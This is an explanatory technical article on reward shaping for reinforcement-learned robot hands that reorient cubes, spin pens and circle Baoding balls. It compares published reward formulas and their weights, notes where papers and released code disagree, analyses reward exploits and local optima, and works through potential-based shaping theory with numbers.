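# Reward shaping and its exploits in learned dexterous in-hand manipulation

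## The task, the hand and how a policy learns from reward

In-hand manipulation means moving an object within the grip of one hand, such as turning a cube to show another face, rolling a screwdriver until its tip points at the screw, or spinning a pen. Robot hands usually acquire such skills through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. People write the formula that produces the reward. A formula that rewards only the finished task gives the controller little guidance, so developers use reward shaping, which adds terms that guide learning towards the task without being the task itself. Hands trained on shaped rewards have turned cubes, pens and pairs of balls, but some have also collected reward in ways nobody intended.

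### Holding an object and moving it

Picking up a cup with a gripper is a static problem. Classical grasp theory can check whether the gripper's contacts prevent the cup from moving, given the contact points and an assumption about friction. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning-based methods, reserves the word "dexterous" for a hand that can change an object's position or orientation without putting it down. To do this, the hand has to break and re-form contacts while still holding the object. A fingertip pushing the side of a cube reaches the limit of its motion after a fraction of a turn. It then has to lift, move back and touch the cube again while the other fingers hold the cube up, a pattern known as finger gaiting.

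The problem is hard to calculate because a finger can push but not pull, and the equations of motion change form each time a finger touches the object or lets go. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as a mixture of continuous decisions (how much force) and discrete ones (where and when to make or break contact), which often takes too much computation to optimise directly. Gravity makes the task harder when the hand faces down, because there is no palm beneath the object to catch it after a small mistake.

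### Four tasks and four hands

Cube reorientation is the standard test. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI placed a block on the palm of a robot hand and gave the controller a target orientation. Once the block came within a tolerance of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), a new target replaced the old one. They counted the targets reached until the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50. According to Abuelsamen, later work has mostly kept this tolerance or tightened it, though the stopping rules differ. Chen, Tippur and colleagues, for example, measure the error when the controller determines that it has reached the target.

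In continuous rotation, the hand turns the object about a given axis for as long as it can, with no final target. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) scores physical trials by net rotation in radians, because the speed of a turning object is hard to measure accurately outside a simulator. Pen spinning is the same task with an object that is much easier to drop. Wang, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"* (2024) that a ball or cube can rest on the palm or fingertips, but a pen held between fingers has no such support. They count half a turn on the real hand as a success.

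The fourth task uses two Baoding balls, the smooth balls that people circle in one palm for exercise. In the benchmark *roto 2.0* (2026), the hand has ten seconds to rotate them around each other as many times as possible. The best result so far on a physical hand is in *No Eyes, No Problem* (Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), where the hand made 225 consecutive half-turns using only joint sensing and on-off touch signals.

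All of these measures count outcomes. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) defines success as ten exchanges of the balls, or one net turn of a single object. A hand that reaches the threshold passes even if it fumbles along the way.

The hardware is less varied than the tasks. The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 joints. Motors in its base pull tendons that drive 20 of the joints independently. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) puts its price above $100,000, a second-hand figure because the maker asks buyers to enquire. The Allegro Hand has four fingers with four joints each, and more than half of the in-hand reorientation papers in Abuelsamen's survey use it; roughly a fifth use the Shadow and an eighth the LEAP Hand. The LEAP also has four fingers and 16 joints. *LEAP Hand* (2023) gives its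 cost as $2,000, one eighth of the Allegro's, and its assembly time as four hours. Chen, Tippur and colleagues used the D'Claw, an open-source hand with three fingers and nine joints, and a modified version with four fingers and twelve joints. Their whole set-up cost less than $5,000.

The choice of hand affects the score. Abuelsamen notes that the LEAP hand turns the cube nearly three times as fast as the Allegro in the same simulated rotation task. Turning speed alone is therefore weak evidence of how good a reward was.

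### What the learner receives

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the policy, which is the trained controller and usually a neural network, receives observations and outputs commands for the fingers. The simulator or robot then runs for one step, and the reward formula returns a number. An episode is a run of steps from a starting position to an ending condition. In the work of Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, a step lasted 80 milliseconds, and a training episode ended when the hand dropped the block, spent eight seconds on one target without reaching it, or reached 50 targets in a row.

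The policy's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The OpenAI team set it to 0.998. Eight seconds is 100 steps, and 0.998¹⁰⁰ is about 0.82, so a reward eight seconds away keeps about 82 per cent of its value. The value halves after nearly 28 seconds. Training with this setting therefore discourages a move that earns reward now but drops the block five seconds later. With γ at 0.9, the same drop would hardly count.

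The most common training algorithm for hands is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It runs the current policy through a large batch of episodes, with some randomness in the actions. A second network, the value network, estimates the expected return from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than estimated, and less likely if the return was lower. It limits the size of each change, then repeats the process with a new batch.

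Nothing in this loop is specific to cubes or fingers, and nothing in it requires careful handling. The designers can specify what they want the policy to do only through the reward. The policy improves through small adjustments to its current behavior, so it may never find a much better technique that is very different from that behavior.

### From simulator to hardware

The OpenAI policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which a large cluster of computers produced in about 50 hours. No physical hand would last that long, so developers train policies in a simulator. They usually vary friction, mass and other physics from episode to episode, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy cannot depend on one exact setting.

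A simulator also provides information that a real robot lacks, such as the object's exact position, speed, weight and friction. The usual pipeline first uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives all of this privileged information. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from signals available on a real robot, such as camera images and joint angles. Chen, Tippur and colleagues explain that a single policy learning from images would have to learn to locate the object and choose the right actions at the same time, whereas a student only has to learn to predict the actions of a competent teacher. *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021) had already used the method with a simulated Shadow Hand, facing both up and down.

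Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, give a recent example of the whole route from simulation to a physical hand. Their teacher policy learns to rotate cylinders with a simulated Allegro hand and is given the object properties that affect contact. The student policy gets only a short history of joint readings, from which it estimates the teacher's internal summary of the object. After a further round of PPO, the student runs on a physical Allegro with no additional training.

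The OpenAI team did not use a teacher. They trained one policy and gave the extra information only to the value network, which is not needed after training. Deshmukh and colleagues also did without a teacher. Wang and colleagues trained one, but a student with only joint sensing failed to copy it and dropped the pen within the first few steps, even in simulation. They instead replayed the teacher's recorded finger commands on the real hand, kept 45 runs in which the pen made more than one full turn, and used those to tune a student they had pre-trained in simulation.

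The reward formula shapes the teacher's behavior in a simulator, and the student inherits that behavior. Abuelsamen remarks that recent work often uses simulated policies to generate training data for other policies, and that a flaw in the reward then reaches the final robot through that data.

### Why not pay only for success?

The simplest reward would be 0 when the object matches the target and -1 at every other step. This reward is hard to exploit, but it is also hard to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) show the difficulty with a row of n switches that the learner must set to a target pattern, flipping one per step. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns. A learner that starts by flipping at random will in practice never reach the target, so every step returns -1 and no action looks better than any other. In their test, a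 standard algorithm could handle at most 13 switches.

A cube in a hand presents much the same problem. Of all the orientations it could take, about one in 19,000 lies within 0.1 radians of a given target (the fraction is (θ − sin θ)/π for a tolerance θ). At 0.4 radians the fraction rises to about one in 300, but an untrained hand will usually drop the cube before it gets there. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used the 0.1-radian tolerance for a simulated Shadow Hand with a block, an egg and a pen, and its baseline algorithm often learned nothing.

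Hindsight experience replay lets a policy learn from failed episodes without changing the reward function. It relabels a failed episode as though the orientation the object reached had been the target, so the policy can learn from it as a success. With this method, Plappert and colleagues got at least partial success on every hand task, and the success-only reward worked better than a dense reward, which varies at every time step with the distance to the target. They suggest that the dense reward pushed the policy to turn the object directly towards the target when it might have done better to secure its grip first. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) similarly warns that shaping can bias a policy towards inferior behaviour.

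That is evidence against shaping, but hindsight needs a target to relabel, and continuous rotation has none. It also needs an algorithm that can learn from old, edited episodes, and PPO is not designed for that. Most developers of hand policies therefore shape the reward. In robot-arm tasks, *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) still finds that stable learning is difficult with a success-only reward.

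### Why not write down "handle it skilfully"?

A developer may want the hand to turn the cube securely, smoothly and economically. Most people can watch two videos and say which hand does this better, but it is harder to define these qualities in terms that a simulator can compute. When the OpenAI team locked one joint of the wrist, they noticed that the policy seemed to handle the block "much more deliberately". They counted successful rotations for both versions, but they judged deliberateness only by watching.

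Each quality has an obvious proxy, but the two soon diverge. Economy might be measured as low motor effort, yet good handling includes a firm squeeze at the right moment. Smoothness might be measured as slow motion of the object, which would rule out pen spinning. Security has the most carefully developed proxy of the three. Chen, Lu and colleagues use the fingertip positions to compute how well the contacts could resist a disturbance in their weakest direction, and reward a high value. The measure is sensible and grounded in grasp theory, but as they acknowledge, it ignores friction and the angle at which each finger meets the surface, so a fingertip on a greasy face counts for as much as one on rubber.

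The qualities also conflict. The most secure hold keeps every finger on the object, but finger gaiting requires lifting them. An onlooker settles that trade-off case by case without noticing, whereas a formula needs a fixed weight for each term, chosen before anyone has seen the behaviour the weights will produce. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues argue more generally that reward engineering does not work where people do not know in advance what acceptable behaviour looks like.

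### Exploits, physics exploits and local optima

Disappointing behaviour can arise in several ways, and the differences matter because the repairs differ.

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, if a reward gives a bonus each time a cube enters the tolerance around a fixed target, the policy could learn to rock the cube across the edge of that zone and collect the bonus twice a second. The fault is in the reward formula, not the physics, since a real hand could do the same. More training would only make the rocking more efficient. Something similar happened with the Baoding balls. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) reports that a reward for the angular speed of the line between the balls sometimes produced "creative strategies" that no longer resembled the task.

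A physics exploit depends on an error in the simulator. For example, a simulator might let a fingertip sink two millimetres into the cube and treat the overlap as a perfect grip. The policy could then learn to swing the cube around on a single finger. The reward formula may be reasonable, since the simulated cube does turn, but on hardware the cube would fall at once. Failure on hardware is not enough to show a physics exploit. The OpenAI hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not model. The policy had never encountered such a hole in simulation, but it had gained nothing from the omission.

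A local optimum is a behaviour that small changes cannot improve, although a very different behaviour would earn more reward. For example, a hand might grip the cube and keep still. Loosening any finger slightly risks a drop and its penalty, so small changes lower the return, while a complete finger gait could earn ten times as much. This policy is not exploiting the reward function, because it earns little and the function already gives more reward to the behaviour the designers want.

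The same motionless grip would be an exploit if the reward for not dropping the cube were so large that holding still was the best available strategy. Watching the hand does not show which it is, because that depends on how much reward the alternative would have earned. An experiment can sometimes settle the question. Finger gaiting never emerged when Wang and colleagues started every training episode near a single pen grasp, but it did when they started from six grasps taken from different moments of a human-style spin. The reward was the same in both cases, so it had favoured gaiting all along, and the policy had been unable to learn it from the single grasp.

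## Reward functions as papers and code state them

The reward formula determines how much reward a policy gets for a motionless grip and how much it would get for a finger gait. Most formulas for in-hand manipulation have one main term for turning the object and several smaller terms for side effects, such as dropping the object or straining the motors. The main term usually takes one of three forms. A progress term rewards reducing the distance to the target since the last step. A closeness term rewards being near the target at every step, whether or not the object is moving. A rotation-rate term rewards turning the object quickly about a chosen axis and needs no target.

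### Progress towards a target

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used three terms to train OpenAI's block-turning policy. The first is

r = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

where dₜ is the distance to the target orientation before the step and dₜ₊₁ is the distance after it. Distance here means an angle. A single rotation about some axis would carry the block from its present orientation to the target, and d is the size of that rotation in radians, so it never exceeds π (half a turn). A step that brings the block 0.05 radians closer earns 0.05. A step that turns it 0.05 radians the wrong way costs 0.05.

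The second term is a success bonus of 5, which the policy receives when d falls below the tolerance of 0.4 radians. The third is a drop penalty of 20, so one drop cancels four bonuses.

No term refers to fingers, forces or grips. The OpenAI team stressed that they had encoded no prior in the reward and used no human demonstrations, yet the policy developed grips from the standard catalogue of human grasps, such as the tip pinch and the tripod. The claim about priors is fair for the fingers, but the formula mildly discourages detours in the block's path, because moving away from the target loses reward immediately and the policy regains it only on the return.

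In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI again rewarded the reduction in distance to the goal, adding 5 for each goal reached and subtracting 20 for a drop. The goals included turning one face of the cube as well as turning the whole cube over.

A group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which works on turning objects using only touch and joint sensing, later switched to a reward with no explicit success or drop term. Dropping the object still lowers the policy's total reward if it ends the episode, because the policy loses everything it would have received afterwards. This implicit penalty is large for a policy that was about to receive a lot of reward and close to zero for one that was receiving little, whereas OpenAI's 20-point drop penalty applies from the start of training.

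### Closeness to a target

A progress reward gives nothing to a hand that holds the block still, but a closeness reward does. The best-known example comes with NVIDIA's simulator for running thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. *Isaac Gym* (2021) lists the reward for its Shadow Hand task as code, which amounts to

r = w₁‖p − p_target‖ + w₂/(|d| + ε) + w₃‖a‖² + success bonus + fall penalty

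The first term measures the distance between the object's position p and its target position in the hand. The second grows as the orientation error d shrinks, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when d reaches zero. The third measures the size of the action a, the commands to the joints. The weights w₁ and w₃ are negative, so the first and third terms are penalties. The code treats the object as fallen once it is more than a set distance from its target position.

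Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, adapted this reward for an Allegro Hand that turns a cube on real hardware. They give a weight and a reason for every term:

| Term | Formula | Weight or value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/(d + 0.1) | 1.0 | Bring the cube near the target orientation |
| Position | ‖p_object − p_goal‖ | −10 | Keep the cube in the hand |
| Action | ‖a‖² | −0.001 | Discourage very large actions |
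| Action delta | ‖present joint targets − previous joint targets‖² | −0.25 | Discourage sudden changes of joint target |
| Joint velocity | ‖joint velocities‖² | −0.003 | Slow the fingers down |
| Success bonus | d < 0.1 | 250 | Reward reaching the target |

The rotation term is about 0.3 when the cube is half a turn from the target and 10 when it is perfectly aligned. Half of that increase comes in the last 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The policy receives this reward at every step, so it collects more by keeping the cube close to the target for longer. The bonus for finishing therefore has to be big enough to make finishing worthwhile.

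The list has no drop penalty. The position term partly serves the same purpose, since it subtracts 0.1 per step when the cube is one centimetre out of place. Abuelsamen adds that the episode resets when the cube is 24 centimetres from its goal position, so the policy also loses its future reward, as in the DLR design.

DeXtreme gives two success thresholds that are hard to reconcile. In the reward table, the hand receives the bonus when d is below 0.1 radians, but in the task description, a new target replaces the old one at 0.4 radians. If both rules applied in the same run, most targets would disappear before the hand could receive the bonus. The two figures probably describe different stages, such as training and testing, but anyone calculating the value of a success has to decide which one to use.

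Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, print the Isaac Gym code for both the Shadow and Allegro hands, including some rules that short formulas tend to omit. In the mode that counts consecutive successes, reaching a target resets the timer, and running out of time incurs half the penalty of a fall. The code can also ignore rotation about the vertical axis, and doubles the tolerance when it does. Lee and colleagues call the whole shaped sum the heuristic reward and distinguish it from a task reward, which is 1 when the object reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

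In their Shadow Hand listing, the code calculates the rotation term but never adds it to the total, although the comment just above lists orientation as part of the total. A policy trained on this code would receive no reward for turning the cube until it happened to earn the bonus. The omission is most likely a copying error in the appendix, since the Allegro listing and Isaac Gym's own code both add the term.

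The general recipe is still in use. For in-hand reorientation, *DexRepNet++* (2026) penalises deviation from a target position, rewards rotational alignment and adds a bonus when the rotation is accurate enough.

### Speed of rotation

Continuous rotation offers no target to measure distance from. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, whose method goes by the name Hora, instead rewards

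r_rot = ω · k

where ω is the object's angular velocity and k is an arrow of length one along the wanted axis. The dot product picks out the part of the spin that is about that axis. A cylinder turning at 0.4 radians per second about the right axis scores 0.4, the same speed in reverse scores −0.4, and tumbling about a perpendicular axis scores nothing.

Rewarding rotation speed alone would favour violent motion, so Hora subtracts penalties for the object's linear speed, for joint torque and for mechanical work. The torque and work penalties overlap, but work is torque multiplied by movement. A finger that presses hard without moving therefore does no work but still incurs the torque penalty, even if the squeeze is well timed.

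Later systems have reused or extended this reward. *PTLD* (Chen, Mukadam and colleagues, 2026) trains an Allegro hand covered in touch sensors and refers the reader to Hora for the reward in its rotation task. RotateIt extends Hora to several axes. According to Abuelsamen, its weight on unwanted rotation starts at zero and gradually moves to −0.1 during training. The policy can then learn to turn the object before it is penalized heavily for unwanted rotation.

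*AnyRotate* (2024) changed the design more, because its hand must rotate objects about any axis while facing in any direction. Abuelsamen reports that its developers could not get a policy to learn from angular velocity in this setting, so they gave it a target that keeps moving ahead of the object. The resulting reward combines all three ideas in this literature: a term for closeness to the moving target, a bonus for each target reached, and a term for rotation about the axis.

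The closeness part uses keypoints, which are imaginary points fixed to the object. If x is the average distance between the object's keypoints and the matching points on the target, the reward is proportional to

1/(e^(ax) + b + e^(−ax))

where a and b are constants. This is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at x = 0. Keypoints let one number cover both position and orientation, because either kind of error moves the points apart.

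The ten reward weights in AnyRotate are 1.0 for keypoint closeness, 5.0 for rotation, 10 for reaching a target, 0.1 for good contact, 0.2 for bad contact, 0.5 for angular velocity, 0.5 for hand pose, 0.1 for work, 0.05 for torque and 50 for the penalty term. AnyRotate caps the rotation reward at 0.025 radians per step before weighting, so a policy can earn at most 0.125 from rotation in one step, however fast the object spins.

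He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation*, used the same task and training framework to compare two finger layouts on the LEAP Hand. They write the reward as

r = r_rot + r_kp + λ r_aux + r_event

The first two parts are the capped rotation reward and the keypoint reward. The auxiliary part rewards contact by several fingers and penalises joint torque, mechanical power, contact by anything other than a fingertip, and angular speed outside a set range. The event part gives a bonus for each target and a penalty for failing early, but no penalty for reaching the time limit.

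The targets are 30 degrees apart. The hand reaches a target when the distances for six keypoints add up to 15 millimetres or less, an average of at most 2.5 millimetres each. The episode ends if the pose error becomes too large, the rotation axis tilts by more than 45 degrees, or every fingertip loses contact. The factor λ rises from zero to one as the policy improves, which gradually increases the penalties for effort and poor contact. At 20 policy steps per second, AnyRotate's cap of 0.025 radians would correspond to half a radian per second, or a full turn in just under 13 seconds.

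He and colleagues describe all of these terms in words but give no weights, which is unfortunate because their study is one of the few to measure directly how hard a hand grips. On hardware, the mean total load on the fingertips was 13.0 newtons for the human-like layout and 10.4 for the symmetric one. The reward includes torque and power at the joints but not fingertip load, so the lighter grip was at most an indirect result of the training objective.

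### Pens and pairs of balls

A pen can spin quickly while one end droops towards the floor, so rewards for pen spinning add a term for tilt. Charlesworth and Montana, who introduced a simulated pen-spinning task in 2020, used the simplest version. Their reward is the speed of the spin minus a penalty for tilt, and neither term depends on how the fingers produce the spin.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues, whose work on spinning real pens started from the Hora code, likewise combine a rotation reward with a penalty that keeps the pen level. Their released code also contains an action penalty, but Abuelsamen found that every configuration sets its weight to zero, so it has no effect on training unless a user changes the weight.

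*Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues, 2019) describes a Shadow Hand circling two Baoding balls. Its system, PDDM, learns to predict how the hand and balls will move, then searches at every step for the commands with the best predicted reward, instead of training a policy in the usual sense. According to Abuelsamen, the released reward subtracts 10 when the wrist is too high, and the printed formula has no such term. Such a specific penalty suggests that an earlier version of the controller had raised its wrist in a way the developers disliked, though the code alone cannot establish that.

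### A seventeen-term reward from 2026

OpenAI's 2018 reward fits on one line, while PTLD defines its reorientation reward in two tables. The tables combine as follows, where δ is the tolerance and ε is again a small constant.

| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1/(d + ε) | 2.0 |
| Success | 1 if d ≤ δ, otherwise 0 | 5.0 |
| Streak | Targets reached ÷ maximum number of targets | 2.0 |
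| Contact | Number of contacts above a threshold | 0.1 |
| Object position | Distance from the starting position | 0.05 |
| Finger pose | Distance from the starting joint angles | −1.0 |
| Fingertip distance | Total distance from fingertips to object | −0.2 |
| Object rotation | Angular speed | −0.05 |
| Joint acceleration | Change in joint velocity | −0.005 |
| Action | Size of the action | −0.005 |
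| Action rate | Change in the action since the last step | −0.2 |
| Joint limits | Amount by which joints exceed their limits | −0.1 |
| Object velocity | Linear speed | −1.0 |
| Torque | Size of the joint torques | −0.5 |
| Work | Torque × joint movement | −4.0 |
| Time-out | 1 if the time limit has passed | −1.0 |
| Time alive | Time since the episode began | −0.01 |

The unusual streak term grows with the number of targets the hand has already reached, so each success brings an immediate bonus and increases later reward. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues included it to encourage the hand to reach several targets in a row. It also means the policy loses more future reward if it drops the object late in a good episode, which is useful because a drop carries no penalty and only resets the episode.

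The finger-pose term, which penalises the hand for moving away from its starting pose, is an example of a developer specifying part of what skilful handling looks like. According to the paper, the term prevents the fingers from curling into positions they cannot recover from and promotes gait-like movements. It encourages the policy to return a finger to its starting pose after the finger pushes the object, which is half of what finger gaiting requires. But it also penalises the policy for leaving the starting pose when a different pose would give a better grip.

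Some terms conflict with each other. The policy has to move its joints to rotate the object, but the reward has a small penalty on the object's angular speed and a penalty on work with a weight of −4.0, the largest of all the penalties. The raw weights don't show which terms matter most, because the quantities have different units and typical sizes. A weight of 4 on a quantity that is usually 0.01 has less influence than a weight of 0.2 on one that is usually 1.

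The table also shows how hard it is to reconstruct a reward function from a published paper. The object-position term has a positive weight, so taken literally it rewards the object for drifting further from its starting position, but the accompanying text describes it as an incentive to keep the object centred. The sign is probably a mistake, or the code converts the distance into something else first. The tolerance is also uncertain, because the main text gives 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), while the appendix gives 20 degrees for simulation and about 30 for the physical hand.

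### What reorientation rewards have in common

Abuelsamen sorted the reward terms of 21 reorientation methods into nine families, reading the released code as well as the papers where possible. Almost every method has a term for tracking a goal or a rotation. The next most common families are penalties on effort, one-off success bonuses, penalties on the object's velocity and drop penalties, each found in about half of the methods.

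The number of terms usually ranges from one to ten, though PTLD has seventeen. DemoStart has only one, a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode. It avoids the difficulty of learning from such a rare signal by starting episodes from states in human demonstrations. AnyRotate and ViserDex each have ten terms. Abuelsamen considers ViserDex the clearest of the 21 specifications because one table gives every equation and weight, and the same weights apply to every object.

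Only four of the 21 methods have a reward term for contact or force. One of these penalises contact between the object and a table, and the other three reward a property of the contact between the hand and the object. AnyRotate distinguishes good from bad fingertip contacts. A method by Lin and colleagues rewards the margin by which the grip could resist a disturbance without slipping. A method by Zhao and colleagues rewards the hand for matching a commanded grasp force.

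Contact terms seem to be becoming less rare in newer work. PTLD and He and colleagues, neither among those three, both reward fingertip contact. Their terms are fairly crude, though. PTLD counts contacts above a threshold, so a fingertip that just passes it earns as much as one with a firm, well-placed hold.

None of the 21 rewards penalises interpenetration, the overlap between simulated bodies that should only touch. One method penalises overlap, but only while preparing reference motions, before the policy starts training. The rewards therefore do not directly discourage physics exploits that rely on overlap, though effort penalties might do so indirectly if deep overlap requires large torques. Domain randomisation might also help, but varying friction and mass does not remove overlap from the simulation.

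It is possible to write such a penalty. In its reward for grasping, which is a separate task from reorientation, *DexRepNet++* includes

r_pen = max(0.01(1 − e^(−(d_table + d_obj))), −100)

where d_table and d_obj are signed depths of penetration into the table and the object. If negative values mean overlap, the penalty grows exponentially as the overlap deepens, down to a floor of −100. Its strength depends heavily on the unit of length. In millimetres, a total overlap of 9.2 would be enough to reach the floor. In metres, an overlap of a full centimetre would cost about 0.0001, and the policy could ignore it.

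Abuelsamen's figures are minimum counts, because a term the survey failed to extract looks the same as one that does not exist. Three of the 21 papers give their weights in equations that did not convert correctly to text. Other papers do omit the numbers. Robot Synesthesia describes its six coefficients only as tuned hyperparameters, so nobody can reconstruct its reward from the paper. DexReMoE mentions a weight for angular velocity in the text but leaves it out of the table of settings.

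A list of weights can also be incomplete because the reward changes during training. DexPBT, a 2023 system that trains an Allegro hand on a robot arm, tightens its success tolerance from 0.075 to 0.01. It multiplies the tolerance by 0.9 every 3,000 steps, provided the policy has succeeded three times. Reaching 0.01 takes 20 reductions, or at least 60,000 steps. Behaviour that earns the success bonus early in training can therefore fail to earn it later.

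### Where the code differs from the paper

When developers release their code, a reader can check the printed reward against the one in the files. Abuelsamen found eight papers, across all kinds of dexterous manipulation, in which the two state different values or terms. Some of the differences concern settings such as the number of simulated environments. The ones that bear on rewards for in-hand manipulation, together with DexPBT's wider set of tasks, are these:

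| System | Printed reward | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| DeXtreme | Action-delta weight of −0.25 | −0.2 in one configuration, −0.01 in another |
| DeXtreme | Penalty on squared joint velocity | Velocity first scaled by a maximum and a tolerance |
| DeXtreme | No time-out term | Time-out term with a weight of zero |
| Visual Dexterity | Penalty on the penultimate joints, with a coefficient of 2 | No such term |
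| PDDM, two balls | No wrist term | −10 when the wrist is too high |
| DexPBT | Four terms for successive stages | Eight terms added together, one multiplied by zero |

The action-delta weight in DeXtreme controls how strongly the reward discourages jerky commands. The −0.2 value comes from the configuration for automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of simulated physics as the policy improves. Handa and colleagues used that method for their best policies, so the relevant difference is probably this smaller one, which makes the penalty a fifth weaker than the paper states. The −0.01 value comes from the configuration with ranges set by hand. It makes the penalty 25 times weaker than the paper states, so a policy trained with it could move its fingers much more abruptly while losing little reward.

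Visual Dexterity, by Chen, Tippur and colleagues, also has the opposite problem. Its configuration file sets a distance weight of −10, the same as the weight on DeXtreme's position term, but the reward code never uses it. Someone who copied the reward from the configuration file would add a term that was not used in training.

None of this shows that the published results are wrong. Developers tidy their code before releasing it, reuse it in later projects and set public defaults that differ from the settings of a particular experiment. A printed weight may also be a typing error. Abuelsamen wrote to all eight papers' authors in September 2026. The clearest answer came from PianoMime's first author, who confirmed that the piano-playing system's released code had produced the results and that the paper might describe the reward imprecisely. The DeXtreme authors had not replied by the October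 deadline, so three weights remain possible for that system's penalty on sudden finger movements.

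## What the formulas pay for, worked through with numbers

A developer can use a reward formula and its weights to calculate the reward for a behaviour before training starts. For example, they can compare a hand that turns the cube to its target with one that rocks the cube, holds it just short of the target or drops it. These calculations identify behaviour that the reward would favour, but training may never find that behaviour, and the smaller terms in the reward may cancel its advantage.

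### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The central theorem on reward shaping dates from 1999. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards a developer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that gives every state of the system a number. For a robot hand, the state includes the positions and speeds of the fingers and the object. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

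F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is higher near the goal, F is generally positive for a step towards the goal and negative for a step away. The theorem guarantees that the best policies with F added are exactly the best policies without it.

Adding up F over an episode shows why. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

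Every potential between the first and the last cancels. In a long episode with γ below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect its starting state, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides named after the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the proof in terms of single actions. Adding F changes the best return available after any action in state s by −Φ(s). This change is the same for every action, so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This matters for robot hands because no trained policy is exactly optimal.

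In this form, the theorem requires Φ to depend only on the state. If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and Φ must be zero there. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the developer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

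When training runs in episodes, the potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends, even at a step limit, because otherwise the last term does not vanish when an episode stops early. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first gives a reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the state with no true reward scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

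The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not cover how quickly training finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for learners that keep a running estimate of the return from each action, adding F to the reward has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience corrects, though a bad guess can make learning very slow. PPO does not keep estimates of this kind, so the equivalence offers only intuition for hand policies.

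### OpenAI's progress reward

For a block with a target orientation, an obvious potential is Φ = −d, where d is the angle still to go. Substituting it into the formula gives

F = dₜ − γdₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − dₜ₊₁) + (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is the progress reward that Andrychowicz and colleagues used. Rearranged, their reward is

r = F − (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁

so it equals potential-based shaping minus a small charge for being away from the target. With γ at 0.998, the charge is 0.002 × d per step. A block a quarter of a turn from its target costs the policy about 0.003 per step, or 0.3 over the eight seconds it has to reach the target. The success bonus is 5, so the charge is minor, and it pushes the policy to finish sooner, which the designers wanted anyway.

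Rocking the block earns almost nothing under this reward. A swing of 0.1 radians towards the target adds 0.1, and the swing back subtracts 0.1. Because of discounting, the later loss counts for slightly less than the earlier gain, so a hand that rocked the block forever would collect a total of about 0.05, compared with 0.1 for a hand that made the first swing and then kept still. Wiewiora makes the general point that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping.

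OpenAI replaced the target after each success. If the target is part of the state, the potential Φ drops sharply when a new one appears. The average angle between two random orientations is about 126 degrees, or 2.2 radians, so Φ would typically fall from −0.4 to −2.2. A strictly potential-based reward would subtract about 1.8 then and add it back as the hand turned the block toward the new target. Over many targets, the shaping would roughly cancel, leaving the bonuses.

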